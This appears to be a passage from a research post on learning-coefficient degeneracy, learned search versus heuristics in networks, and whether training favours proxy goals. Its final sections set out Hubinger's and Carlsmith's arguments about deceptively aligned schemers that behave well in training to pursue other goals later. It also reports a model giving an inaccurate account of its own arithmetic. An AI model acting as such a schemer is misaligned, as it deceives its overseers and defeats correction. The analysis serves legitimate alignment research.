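The argument depends on the measured fall in λ, because the paper's formulas alone don't rank the basins. For this network they put λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for a memorizing solution and at about 80,900 for a typical generalizing one, which would make memorizing more degenerate. The generalizing solution's λ falls below the higher memorizing figure only if it effectively uses at most 343 of its 1,024 units, and below the lower figure only if it uses at most 35. The formulas also count different things, since the one for memorizing holds the incoming weights fixed and counts only the outgoing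 ones.

Cullen and colleagues found that the final λ grew in proportion to the width of the network, even though networks of every width generalized. This result also fits poorly with Wentworth's picture of a compact general solution surrounded by free parameters. If the addition algorithm fixed a set number of parameters, extra hidden units would leave λ unchanged.

λ doesn't explain the delay either, since an ideal Bayesian learner would prefer the general solution from the start. Gradient descent finds it late because the lookup table is easier to reach. The outgoing weights can fit the training sums quickly while the hidden units are still close to random, and the hidden units only later receive a gradient that reflects the structure of the task. In grokking, training therefore seems to find the specialized solution first even though the general one is more degenerate. But these runs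 also used weight decay, which might have pushed the network toward the general solution and lowered λ as a side effect. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a preference for low λ caused the switch.

### Networks that stop inferring and start remembering

Training can also shift a network from a general method toward specialized ones. In-context learning is a model's ability to work out a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), transformers could classify synthetic data either by using the examples in the input or by recalling labels stored in their weights. In-context learning emerged during training but often disappeared later. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that the final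 strategy was a hybrid of in-context learning and recall from weights, so the networks didn't necessarily stop using the context altogether.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested whether λ could explain such a switch. Each task was a hidden rule that multiplies eight input numbers by eight fixed weights and adds the results. The network received a series of up to 16 inputs with their slightly noisy outputs, all from one rule, and had to predict each output from the examples before it. The researchers drew a fixed set of rules at random and used only those in training.

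The general solution is ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates the rule directly from the examples and works for any rule. The specialized solution stores all the training rules and weights each one by how well it fits the examples so far.

Suppose the task had only one multiplier, and the network was given an example in which an input of 1 produced an output of 0.5. With the amount of noise in these experiments, ridge regression would estimate the multiplier at 0.44. A network that has stored 1 and −2 as the only multipliers in use would estimate it at almost exactly 1, because −2 fits far worse. This specialized estimate is much better than ridge regression's if the true multiplier is 1, but much worse if it is a new one, such as 0.5.

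Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps, varying the number of rules from 1 to 32,768. They also trained one network on an unlimited supply of rules.

| Number of training rules | Error on new rules during training | Solution at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Lowest within about 40 steps | Stored rules |
| 6 or 8 | Dips part of the way toward the general solution's error, then rises | Stored rules |
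| 16 to 128 | Falls toward the general solution's error, then rises | Stored rules |
| 182 or 256 | Falls, then rises part of the way | In between |
| 362 or more | Falls and stays low | General solution |

The general phase lasted longer when there were more rules to store. Error on new rules was lowest after about 2,600 steps with 16 rules and after 14,700 steps with 128.

The trade-off between loss and λ in the free energy predicts this pattern. Storing the rules always gives the lowest loss on the training tasks, but as the number of rules grows, its advantage in loss shrinks and its λ rises. With very few rules, the specialized solution has both the lower loss and the lower λ, so training should not pass through the general one. With an intermediate number, the general solution has the lower λ and should come first, until the specialized solution's lower loss outweighs its higher λ.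 Estimates from the finished networks agreed with this prediction. Among the networks that stored their rules, λ rose with the number of rules and passed the general solution's value at about the point where the temporary general phase began to appear.

Carroll and colleagues used no weight decay, which removes one rival explanation, but other results fit less well. Above 32 rules the estimated λ stopped rising, perhaps because the networks stored only an approximation of the rules. During training, the estimated λ spiked around the time of the switch for some of the smaller sets of rules, but not clearly for the larger ones. A Bayesian learner with enough data would always settle on the stored rules, whereas the transformers trained on 362 or more rules never left the general solution. Smaller networks stopped switching at slightly lower numbers of rules, so limited capacity may be part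 of the reason. The researchers also considered whether the networks had trained too little or had lost the ability to change late in training, but reached no firm conclusion.

The grokking results need a different explanation. Carroll and colleagues point out that their trade-off describes a move to a more complex solution with lower loss, while grokking is a move to a simpler solution with about the same loss.

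### How much data does it take to specialize?

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, worked out when the switch should happen in a simpler task. Each document is a series of T tokens from a vocabulary of K and has one of D topics. A topic is a fixed list of probabilities for the K tokens. A network trains on N documents to predict each next token.

The general solution estimates the probabilities from the document itself. If a token has appeared c times among the first t, its estimated probability of coming next is

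(c + 1)/(t + K).

With a vocabulary of 32, a token that has appeared three times among the first eight gets a probability of 4/40, or 10 percent, and one that hasn't appeared gets 1/40, or 2.5 percent. The same formula applies to every topic, including new ones. The specialized solution stores the D topics, infers the document's topic from the first few tokens, and predicts with the stored probabilities. It needs only about log D tokens to identify the topic, so it becomes accurate much sooner in each document.

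Storing the topics requires D(K − 1) numbers, since the K probabilities in each topic have to sum to one. Cagnetta and Christensen show that an ideal learner, which has to estimate these numbers from the training documents, pays an extra loss per token of about

D(K − 1)/(2NT).

The specialized solution therefore becomes worthwhile when the number of training tokens, NT, exceeds the number of topic parameters, roughly DK. Summed over a document, the extra loss is λ/N, where λ is half the number of topic parameters. This λ describes the ideal learner's model of the topics, and the researchers did not estimate λ for their transformers.

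The general formula belongs to a family of rules with about K² parameters, however many topics there are. A learner that has to find the formula within this family incurs a penalty of about K²/(2NT), so the formula should appear once that penalty is smaller than the formula's advantage over guessing every token with equal probability.

With a vocabulary of 32, documents of 128 tokens and 512 topics, the general solution should appear at roughly 17 documents and the specialized one should take over at around 128, by my calculation from the paper's formulas. With only 32 topics, the specialized solution would need about 8 documents, so the general one would never appear. The reasoning is the same as in the break-even argument for search.

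Cagnetta and Christensen tested the theory on single-block transformers with about 50,000 to 3 million parameters, using four runs for each setting. When they plotted the loss on the training topics against NT/DK, the curves for different vocabularies, numbers of topics and document lengths coincided. The loss on new topics first dropped, then rose steeply where NT was close to DK. The agreement with the theory is impressive because they had no free constants to adjust.

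They object to calling the specialized solution "memorizing", because it stores the topics rather than the documents. It also predicts new documents well, as long as the topics are familiar. They conclude that the general phase has to end as the training data grow, unless something limits the network's size or its training.

Such a limit seems to have applied in the regression experiment. Storing 362 rules of eight numbers takes 2,896 parameters, and the network saw about 2.5 billion examples during training. Nobody has derived the same count for regression, but if it holds there, this was more than 800,000 times the amount of data at which specialization becomes worthwhile. In that case, a shortage of data is unlikely to explain why the network kept the general solution. Limited capacity may be a better explanation, because Carroll and colleagues used the same network for every number of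 rules, while Cagnetta and Christensen chose the best network width and training settings for each amount of data.

### Variety as well as number

Many similar tasks may push a network toward a general method less strongly than a few very different ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, using regression rules with ten weights each. They treated each rule as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained ten-layer transformers only on rules within a chosen angle of one fixed direction. A limit of 15 degrees keeps the rules similar, while 180 degrees lets them point anywhere. Each input contained 50 examples of a newly drawn rule.

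Networks trained on angles below about 120 degrees did well only on rules from the training region. Those trained on larger angles did about equally well in every direction, including the one directly opposite the center of the training region. Adding noise to the outputs raised the transition to about 135 degrees.

The transition stayed near 120 degrees in both three and ten dimensions, and for networks with two or three layers. An angle of 120 degrees takes in 75 percent of all directions in three dimensions but 94 percent in ten, so the share of possible rules that training covers can't explain this threshold.

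The general solution won here even though it wasn't the best possible fit to the training tasks. An ideal Bayesian learner given the limits of the training region would never guess a rule outside it, so it would do badly on those rules. The transformers did better on them because they had failed to learn this optimum. When the training region was narrow, the transformers did learn to exploit its limits, and with only a few examples they beat ordinary least squares, the general formula for noise-free data. Goddard and colleagues did not estimate λ, but the result makes sense as a trade-off between fit and complexity. Learning the limits of a small region improves predictions much more than learning the limits of one that includes almost every rule, so a small region does more to justify the extra parameters.

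They also trained 480 networks on different combinations of angle and number of rules, from 4 rules to 2,048. Networks trained on too few rules failed on new rules even from the training region. Those trained on many rules from a narrow region handled new rules only from that region, while those trained on many rules from a wide region handled new rules from anywhere. A planner would presumably also need many goals spread over a wide area, since a thousand trips to neighboring rooms might only teach an agent to navigate one part of the maze.

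### Changing the winner by changing the data

In the experiments so far, λ changed along with the number of tasks or the stage of training, so something else could have determined the winner. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) set out to change λ and see whether the outcome changed too.

Their networks had to judge whether a string of up to 40 brackets was properly nested, as `(())` is. The string `())(` has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but it isn't properly nested because it closes a bracket before opening it. The training data contained no strings with equal numbers but improper nesting, so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting the two kinds of bracket. The researchers then found out which rule a network had learned by testing it on the missing strings, which it would accept if it was counting and reject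 if it was checking the nesting.

Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training string would change λ for networks that counted and for networks that checked the nesting. Giving more weight to strings such as `()))`, which would be properly nested without the last two brackets, was estimated to raise λ most for the nesting networks relative to the counting ones. They generated about 18,300 strings of this kind and put two copies of each into the 200,000-string training set, in place of other incorrect strings. As they had intended, λ rose substantially for the nesting networks and barely changed for the counting ones.

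They then trained 100 new networks on the altered data, and all of them learned to count. Average accuracy on the missing strings was 0.4 percent, compared with 31 percent for 100 networks trained on the original data.

To favor nesting, they added strings whose counts of opening and closing brackets differed by two. They expected this to raise λ for the counting networks, but it lowered λ for both kinds. The drop was larger for the nesting networks, so nesting still gained relative to counting. Average accuracy on the missing strings rose to 49.7 percent.

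I think this is the best evidence here that λ affects which solution training finds, because the outcome followed the measured change in λ even when λ changed in a way the researchers hadn't planned. But the added strings may have altered more than λ. A half-learned nesting rule might easily accept `()))`, because the string goes wrong only at the end. Thousands of such strings could therefore make the nesting rule harder to reach, whatever the λ of the fully learned rule. To rule this out, researchers would have to change λ for the fully learned solutions without changing how useful the partly learned ones are.

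In the same paper, Wang and Murfet changed the training of a language model with 3 million parameters to target the induction circuit, which continues a repeated phrase by looking up what followed it earlier in the text. When they gave zero weight to the tokens that most strongly involved the circuit, it barely formed. Giving those tokens four times the usual weight made it form sooner. The circuit is general because it works on phrases the model has never seen, but training builds it only if it reduces the loss often enough. The method's measurements currently take a lot of computation, about 500 times as much as training the model in this experiment.

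### Fit, cost and planning

Degeneracy seems to matter most when two solutions fit the training data about equally well, as in modular addition and the bracket task. When one solution fits better, it can win with enough data despite a higher λ. Similarly, the network in the redundant-digits experiment learned two clues because using both lowered the loss.

Neither tendency inherently favors general methods. In regression and the topic model, the general method was less complex only when there were many tasks. In the bracket task, most networks trained on the original data learned the shallower rule of counting brackets.

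For the maze, this suggests that a planner is most likely to beat specialized rules when there are many varied errands and little data on each. If the rules fit the training errands even slightly better, more data on the same errands should eventually favor them. The planner can keep its advantage if new kinds of errand keep arriving. In the topic model, this would mean that the number of topics grows as fast as the number of documents, so that NT never becomes much larger than DK.

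However, none of the general methods in these experiments is a planner. Ridge regression is closely related to the least-squares formula, which Sourbut raised as an awkward case for Wentworth's definition of search because it doesn't compare alternatives. Its goal also can't vary, because the aim is always an accurate prediction and only the rule to estimate changes from one input to the next. The specialized solutions aren't much like a collection of shallow rules either. To use its stored topics, a network has to weigh all of them against the evidence in the document, which is more sophisticated than a rule like "turn left at a red wall."

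The general methods here are also unusually easy to build. The formula for the next token needs little more than counting, and a transformer with one block can learn it. These experiments therefore support the idea that a method shared across many tasks can need fewer effective parameters than separate solutions, but they don't test how many a long search needs when it is stored without a loop, or how hard it is to build parts that are useful only together.

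## Do trained networks contain search, heuristics or both?

In the experiments so far, researchers could write down the candidate solutions in advance, but they can't do that for chess or poetry. To find out what a network has learned on such a task, they read its internal signals, then change them and see how the output responds. Some networks represent moves or words well before producing them, others combine many partial rules, and the best-studied chess network does both.

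### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move in one pass through its 15 layers. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, because shallow rules were less likely to be enough to solve them. Each puzzle has a single best line, which begins with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up.

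The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the signals for one square from the altered run into the original. This technique, called activation patching, measures how much the output depends on what the network stores at that square. In layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move as much as a drop in its probability from 50 to 13 percent would. The largest effect among unrelated squares averaged less than a third as large in log odds. A probe, a simple model trained to read a network's signals, predicted the follow-up move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a network with random weights.

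This is good evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does. In puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the squares involved in one often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh in a line, counting both players' moves, which seemed close to the limit. The network used different attention heads for different kinds of position, so it may have several specialized forms of look-ahead.

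Leela Chess Zero's network has no loop, which should limit how far it can look ahead and make it rely on heuristics beyond that point. There is now evidence that those heuristics can override the look-ahead.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles that the network would have solved by stopping at an intermediate layer but got wrong in its final output. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects than Jenner and colleagues had measured. But 87 percent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favored safe moves. When the researchers weakened the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change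 led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and to fail 129 that it had previously solved.

The training objective does not explain these mistakes. Leela's network learns to imitate the choices of the full engine's search, and on these puzzles an average of 93.1 percent of that search's effort went to the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues think the positions probably never came up in training. They suggest that the network carried over a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games. Finding a planner inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

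### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid to get them all onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies have examined a small recurrent network trained to play the game by reinforcement learning. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and has no built-in model of how moves change the board.

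Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network built several routes at a time, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked.

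To test whether the plans affected behavior, Bush and colleagues edited them in levels with a short and a long solution to try to make the agent take the long one. Editing the last layer worked 98.8 percent of the time for the agent's own route and 80.6 percent for a box's route, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 percent for edits based on random probes.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90 percent accuracy. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers let the network run for six steps before it could move, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared, which suggests that it had learned to stall while it finished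 planning.

They were less sure that this was search. They defined search as generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out and choosing the one with the highest value. They couldn't find a value for each plan inside the network and concluded with low confidence that the network did not search in this sense.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the network's weights, found something closer to a comparison of routes. It identified 59 of the network's 96 channels that store its plan. Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Where two routes conflict, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other. The network therefore chooses between routes square by square, and it may never calculate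 a value for a whole plan.

### Writing toward a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, often selects a rhyme before it writes the line, even though it produces one word at a time. After a line ending in "grab it", signals for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before the model began the next line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" signal, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they inserted a signal for either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time.

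The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model does not always plan or the method misses some plans. Their method gave satisfying results on about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method to test 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's signals over lines ending in one rhyme sound, did the same for another sound, and added the difference to the model's signals at the end of a new line. Most of the models then rhymed with the new sound about as often as they had with the original one. The method also worked for answers to questions, where pushing a model from an answer like "eye" toward one like "heart" made it switch from "an" to "a" before reaching the noun.

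Even the smallest models showed some planning, and larger models and those trained to follow instructions showed more. But the two tasks used partly different mechanisms. In one 9-billion-parameter model, two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the effect of changing the rhyme in four examples, yet the heads that carry rhyme information contributed little to answering questions. This looks more like separate mechanisms with a similar structure than one planner that serves many goals.

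These models are much weaker than current AI agents. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that whether modern agents internally optimize a goal was unresolved. Reasoning models complicate the question because they can also search by writing out their reasoning. Sandmann and colleagues describe such a model as guiding a search through possible chains of reasoning, and reinforcement learning then updates its weights to make successful chains more likely. An agent could therefore plan well in writing without having a planner that works within a single forward pass.

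### Arithmetic and orbits

Arithmetic has well-known general methods, but language models don't necessarily use them. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) classifies neurons in a language model by the simple rules they follow. One neuron, for example, favors answers such as 5 and 905. The paper lists two rules for it, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for results that match a digit pattern. A neuron like this can't do a sum alone, but many together can single out the right answer.

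Lindsey and colleagues found a simpler version of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates that the sum is near 92. In parallel, it uses a stored rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate is enough to pick out 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the one.

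The circuits that small networks learn for modular addition may all be parts of one algorithm, and Haiku's two routes might also be described that way. Each route covers a whole range of sums, and the model reuses them. The rule for 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the end of a time interval in an astronomical table and the publication year of a journal volume. These partial rules share a part across many tasks, as the maze rules could share a detector for red walls.

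*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets without learning a general law. The researchers gave it a small amount of new information and tested how it extrapolated. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have extrapolated to the correct gravitational forces, but the formula that best fitted its force predictions made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with training sets of up to 20 billion tokens, and that the reason was unclear.

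This experiment rules out only one general solution, so I don't think it shows that the model was using a collection of shallow rules. Kepler described orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them with a force, and the ellipse is itself a compact, general description. A model that only has to predict the next position might do well by fitting such curves.

### Can the search take a different goal?

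A general-purpose optimizer has to accept a wide range of goals, so the goal would have to be an input that the rest of the optimizer can use. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) suggests this input as a likely place to look for general search in a network.

A debate about in-context learning shows why the requirement matters. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers trained on regression problems contain a learned optimizer, with layers that carry out something like gradient descent on the squared error of the network's predictions for the examples in its input. Critics replied that these layers can't minimize anything else. Applying a fixed formula for the derivative of the squared error is different from being able to take the derivative of any function.

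Suppose the network has to find a single multiplier from three examples, where every input is 1 and the target outputs are 1, 1 and 10. The multiplier with the smallest squared error is 4, the average of the outputs, while the one with the smallest absolute error is 1, their median. A network built around the squared error will move toward 4, and it has no input that would let us choose the absolute error instead. The critics added that if an optimizer doesn't have to accept other goals, every program is an optimizer, because we can always invent a function that is highest when the program does exactly what it does.

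People on the other side accepted that retargeting was a sensible requirement but asked what would satisfy it. Would it be enough if the prompt could switch the network between three kinds of error? Would it still count if someone had to change a parameter inside the network, and how many parameters could they change before the result was a new circuit? There may be no sharp boundary, but the question still helps to sort the other cases.

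Leela's look-ahead resembles the regression example. It handles new positions, just as the regression network handles new data, but it always looks for good moves in ordinary chess. Nobody in these studies found a way to make it pursue a different goal, such as losing its queen as fast as possible. Sandmann and colleagues changed how much weight the network gave to safety, but this altered the balance among the things it weighs and did not give it a new goal.

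The Sokoban network is more flexible. It reads the target squares from the board, so each level gives it new destinations, just as each errand gives the route planner in the maze a new destination. Bush and colleagues showed that it forms plans in levels with extra boxes and targets. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage with one that could handle boards of any size, and it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training levels in both dimensions. However, its goal always has the form "get the boxes onto these squares". The edits to its plans changed the route to the targets but not the targets themselves.

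Rhyme planning is the easiest of the three to redirect, since changing a planned word changes the line that leads up to it. The planned word works much like the content of a goal slot. Although the model holds more than one candidate for the last word, the studies don't show it comparing different ways of reaching that word, which would be evidence of search. A model could write toward "rabbit" using learned associations between rabbits and hunger.

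Each network thus meets part of the definition. The Sokoban network comes closest to meeting all of it, though only within one kind of task.

### Search built from heuristics

Some researchers think of neural networks as bags of heuristics. In this view, each layer applies many simple functions, such as looking up a fact or checking a condition, and later layers combine the results. This doesn't rule out search, because search could itself be made of heuristics.

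The Sokoban network is the clearest example. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the small sets of weights that build its plans:

- Some mark the first step of a route next to a box or a target.
- Others extend a route by one square in the same direction, or, more weakly, around a corner.
- Walls and other obstacles contribute negative signals, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it, so that another route can take over.

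None of these rules evaluates a complete plan, but together they search from both ends and back out of dead ends.

Even the agent's preference for short routes comes from the way the rules interact. The agent loses 0.1 points of reward for every step in training, but the signals that represent its plan do not encode route length. It usually takes a short route because that route is the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for an optimizer that training produces, and note that its internal objective differs from the reward it was trained on, though harmlessly in this case.

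Supporters of the bag-of-heuristics view acknowledge that with enough simple functions we can describe any computation as a bag of heuristics, including A*, so we can't tell from the description alone which kind of solution a network has learned. For the question of parameter space, it is more useful to ask how often the network reuses each rule. The Sokoban network applies the same small sets of weights at every square and on every pass, so a few rules can produce plans of many lengths. The researchers trained it only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when they strengthened the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4. A rule like "turn left at the red wall" wouldn't help on a larger board without a red wall.

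I argued earlier that whether training can reach a planner in small steps depends on whether a partly built planner is useful. A rule that extends a route by one square could help with boxes close to their targets before the network can plan anything longer, and each improvement would make longer plans possible. If training builds planners this way, the low-hanging fruit prior is less of an obstacle to them than the all-or-nothing example suggested. This remains a guess, because the studies did not track these rules through training.

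### Why did training produce these mechanisms?

The planners and arithmetic rules in these studies are not evidence that degeneracy favors either kind of solution, because training also selects for performance, and the architecture and data affect what it can find.

The task, the training data and the architecture probably all encouraged planning in the Sokoban agent. Short-sighted moves in Sokoban can make a level unsolvable, and the agent trained on hundreds of thousands of different levels, so a network of shallow rules might have scored worse. The architecture also reuses weights, so it can store a local search rule in few parameters. Weight reuse can't be the whole explanation, though, since Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without recurrence. Leela's network learned from the output of a search program, so imitating a few steps of search directly lowered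 its loss.

The choice of what to study also affects the results. Jenner and colleagues, for example, deliberately picked positions where look-ahead was likely. Simple heuristics are easier to recognize than complicated algorithms, so researchers probably find more of them. Probes can also mislead. NicholasKees and janus note that a probe for king safety might instead be detecting how many pieces are left on the board. Editing the signals is a stronger test, but changing one concept without disturbing others is hard. NicholasKees and janus also warn that a negative result may only mean that the network stores something in an unexpected form. This may have happened in Sokoban, where researchers looked for a single value per plan and didn't find one, but a later study of the weights found routes competing locally.

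None of these studies appears to have measured a learning coefficient or a basin volume. The Sokoban network would be a good place to start, because Bush and colleagues saved a copy of it after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. As its plans became easier to read, its performance also improved more with extra computation time. Estimating λ for each copy, with regret in place of the loss, would show whether the network became more or less degenerate as it learned to plan. To test the volume argument, researchers would need to compare its basin with that of a second network that plays equally well using unrelated rules. Such a network might be impossible to train, in which case performance alone could explain why training produced a planner.

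## What does a goal cost in parameters, and is a simple proxy cheaper than the intended target?

The Sokoban network gets its target squares from the board, so its weights only have to encode the rule that boxes belong on those squares. If an optimizer's input doesn't specify the goal, its weights have to encode the goal too. Suppose training has produced such an optimizer with a goal slot (which real networks may lack), and only the slot's content is undetermined. If several goals lead to the same behavior in training, the volume argument favors the one that constrains the parameters least, which might be a proxy rather than the intended goal.

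### Three ways to fill the slot

The most direct way to encode a goal is to describe it in full in the weights. If the designers reward a mouse for reaching cheese, the weights that encode its goal could specify cheese from scratch, as something yellow, wedge-shaped and so on. A more complicated goal needs a longer description and therefore more parameters.

If a network already has a cheese detector, its goal slot can simply point to that detector. The slot then only has to single out the detector from the network's other concepts, however complicated the detector is.

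The slot can also hold a goal unrelated to cheese, such as collecting gold coins for as long as possible. A network that knew it was in training could work out at run time that training alters networks that ignore the cheese, and that reaching the cheese now would let it collect coins later. It would then go to the cheese, but this reasoning takes far more understanding than a maze-running mouse has.

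*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) names the models that fill the slot in these ways. An internally aligned model has the designers' goal as its own. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the designers want and doing it, so its slot holds a pointer. A deceptively aligned model has some other goal and behaves well in training only because doing so serves that goal. Hubinger compares them to three people who would all follow the Bible: Jesus, who shares God's values; Martin Luther, who wants to do whatever the Bible says; and Blaise Pascal, who wants to stay out of hell.

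### Which goal is simplest?

Hubinger assumes that training is so demanding and varied that every surviving model fully understands what the designers want and behaves perfectly. The three types then perform equally well on the training data, so the inductive bias of training determines which one it produces. Hubinger treats each model as a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective. All three types need about the same world model and procedure, so any difference in simplicity comes from the objective.

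An internally aligned model has to store the whole training objective, while a corrigibly aligned model stores only a pointer to it. The pointer still has to pick out the right thing in every situation that training covers. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother, a short rule that fails if a human raised the duckling. A pointer to "what the designers want" could likewise pick out whatever one particular person says, or whatever a certain computer has stored, and ruling out such mistakes takes more parameters.

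A deceptively aligned model needs only the simplest goal that extends into the long term, such as making paperclips. Specifying that goal takes the same number of parameters however complicated the designers' objective is. Hubinger concludes that once the objective is complex enough, the deceptive model is the simplest of the three. It does worse on speed because it needs extra computation to get from its paperclip goal to the behavior that training rewards.

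Hubinger reaches a similar conclusion for training whose outcome depends on its early steps. A network that has picked up rough proxies only has to extend them into the future, which Hubinger considers a small change. Perfecting a proxy or a pointer takes many steps, each improving performance less than the last. But extending a goal into the future is a small change only if the network can already plan that far ahead. Some proxies also apply only at a particular moment, such as "start wrapping up when the task is nearly over", and it's unclear what their long-term version would be.

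### Could an aligned model use the same pointer?

One reader of Hubinger's talk objected that a deceptive model has to represent what training rewards, or it couldn't behave well. If that information is in the world model, an aligned model has it too, and its goal slot can point to it. That pointer might take no more parameters than the deceptive model's pointer to paperclips. If the information isn't in the world model, the deceptive model has to derive it at run time, and an aligned model with the goal "do whatever training rewards" could do the same.

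After talking with Hubinger, the reader withdrew the objection and reported Hubinger's answer. The comparison considers only simplicity, and the simplest world model might be little more than the laws of physics. The network would work out everything else as it ran, including that people exist and what they want. Its weights would then contain no concept of the training objective for a slot to point to, so an aligned model would have to encode the objective in full. The only very simple goal Hubinger knew of that would produce perfect behavior in training was an arbitrary one, held by a model that discovers deception is useful for achieving it.

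This answer is consistent, but it describes a network unlike any that developers train. Working out human wishes from physics would take far more computation than a network can do for each output. Language models store a vast number of concepts in their weights, so the objection still seems sound for them.

Even if a model needs few parameters to point to the reward, it may need more to point to the intended goal, as an aligned model must. Training rewards exactly what the designers intend only if the rewards are flawless. "Reward" is also ambiguous, as Hubinger notes, because it could mean the result of a formula or the value held in certain transistors.

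### How much could a schemer save?

Carlsmith examines the same question with a different measure of simplicity. Hubinger measures the length of the program that would result from rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Carlsmith prefers what he calls parameter simplicity, by which an algorithm is simpler if the network uses fewer parameters to encode it. Training plausibly favors algorithms that are simpler in this sense because they leave more parameters for other useful work. Carlsmith leaves open how to measure parameter simplicity, but the effective parameter count is a natural candidate.

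A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, is a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A great many long-term goals could motivate such a plan, so training can produce a schemer with the simplest of them. Far fewer goals qualify if the model has to pursue the designers' goal for its own sake.

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model needs to store a concept such as honesty. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them for concepts of this complexity, and stores at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the network.

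But the schemer has to understand honesty anyway, if only to imitate it. It saves only the parameters needed to turn the concept into a goal, and Carlsmith expects these to be far fewer than the parameters needed to represent the concept. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a network has both concepts, it's not obvious that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

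Carlsmith puts a limit on the difference by imagining a network with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion. A 50-bit address is long enough to identify any one of them. If each bit takes one parameter, pointing to a concept of average simplicity takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest possible goal. Fifty parameters are one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

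Carlsmith also doubts what the argument predicts. If training selected strongly for simple goals and for nothing else, it might produce a model whose goal is to maximize hydrogen, even though its training was entirely about gold coins. This is less likely if a goal takes fewer parameters to represent when it is prominent in training, but then the intended goal takes fewer parameters too.

### Ten bits against a billion examples

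It makes sense to compare the saving with the size of the network if the benefit is freeing parameters for other work. But in the volume argument, each bit halves the volume regardless of the network's size, so a saving of 50 bits multiplies the volume by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

Suppose a network has a million concepts that are equally easy to point to. Each bit of the pointer rules out half of them, so picking one out takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. If the intended goal takes 20 bits to specify and a proxy takes only 10, the proxy has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the parameter-space volume. The rest of the network is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the ratio.

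An ideal Bayesian learner weighs this against how well the goals fit the data. If the intended goal has a loss that is lower by ΔL per example, n examples multiply its odds by e^(nΔL). To cancel the proxy's advantage, nΔL has to reach ln 1,024, which is 6.93. With a billion examples, a ΔL of about 7 × 10⁻⁹ nats is enough. (A nat is the unit of loss that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

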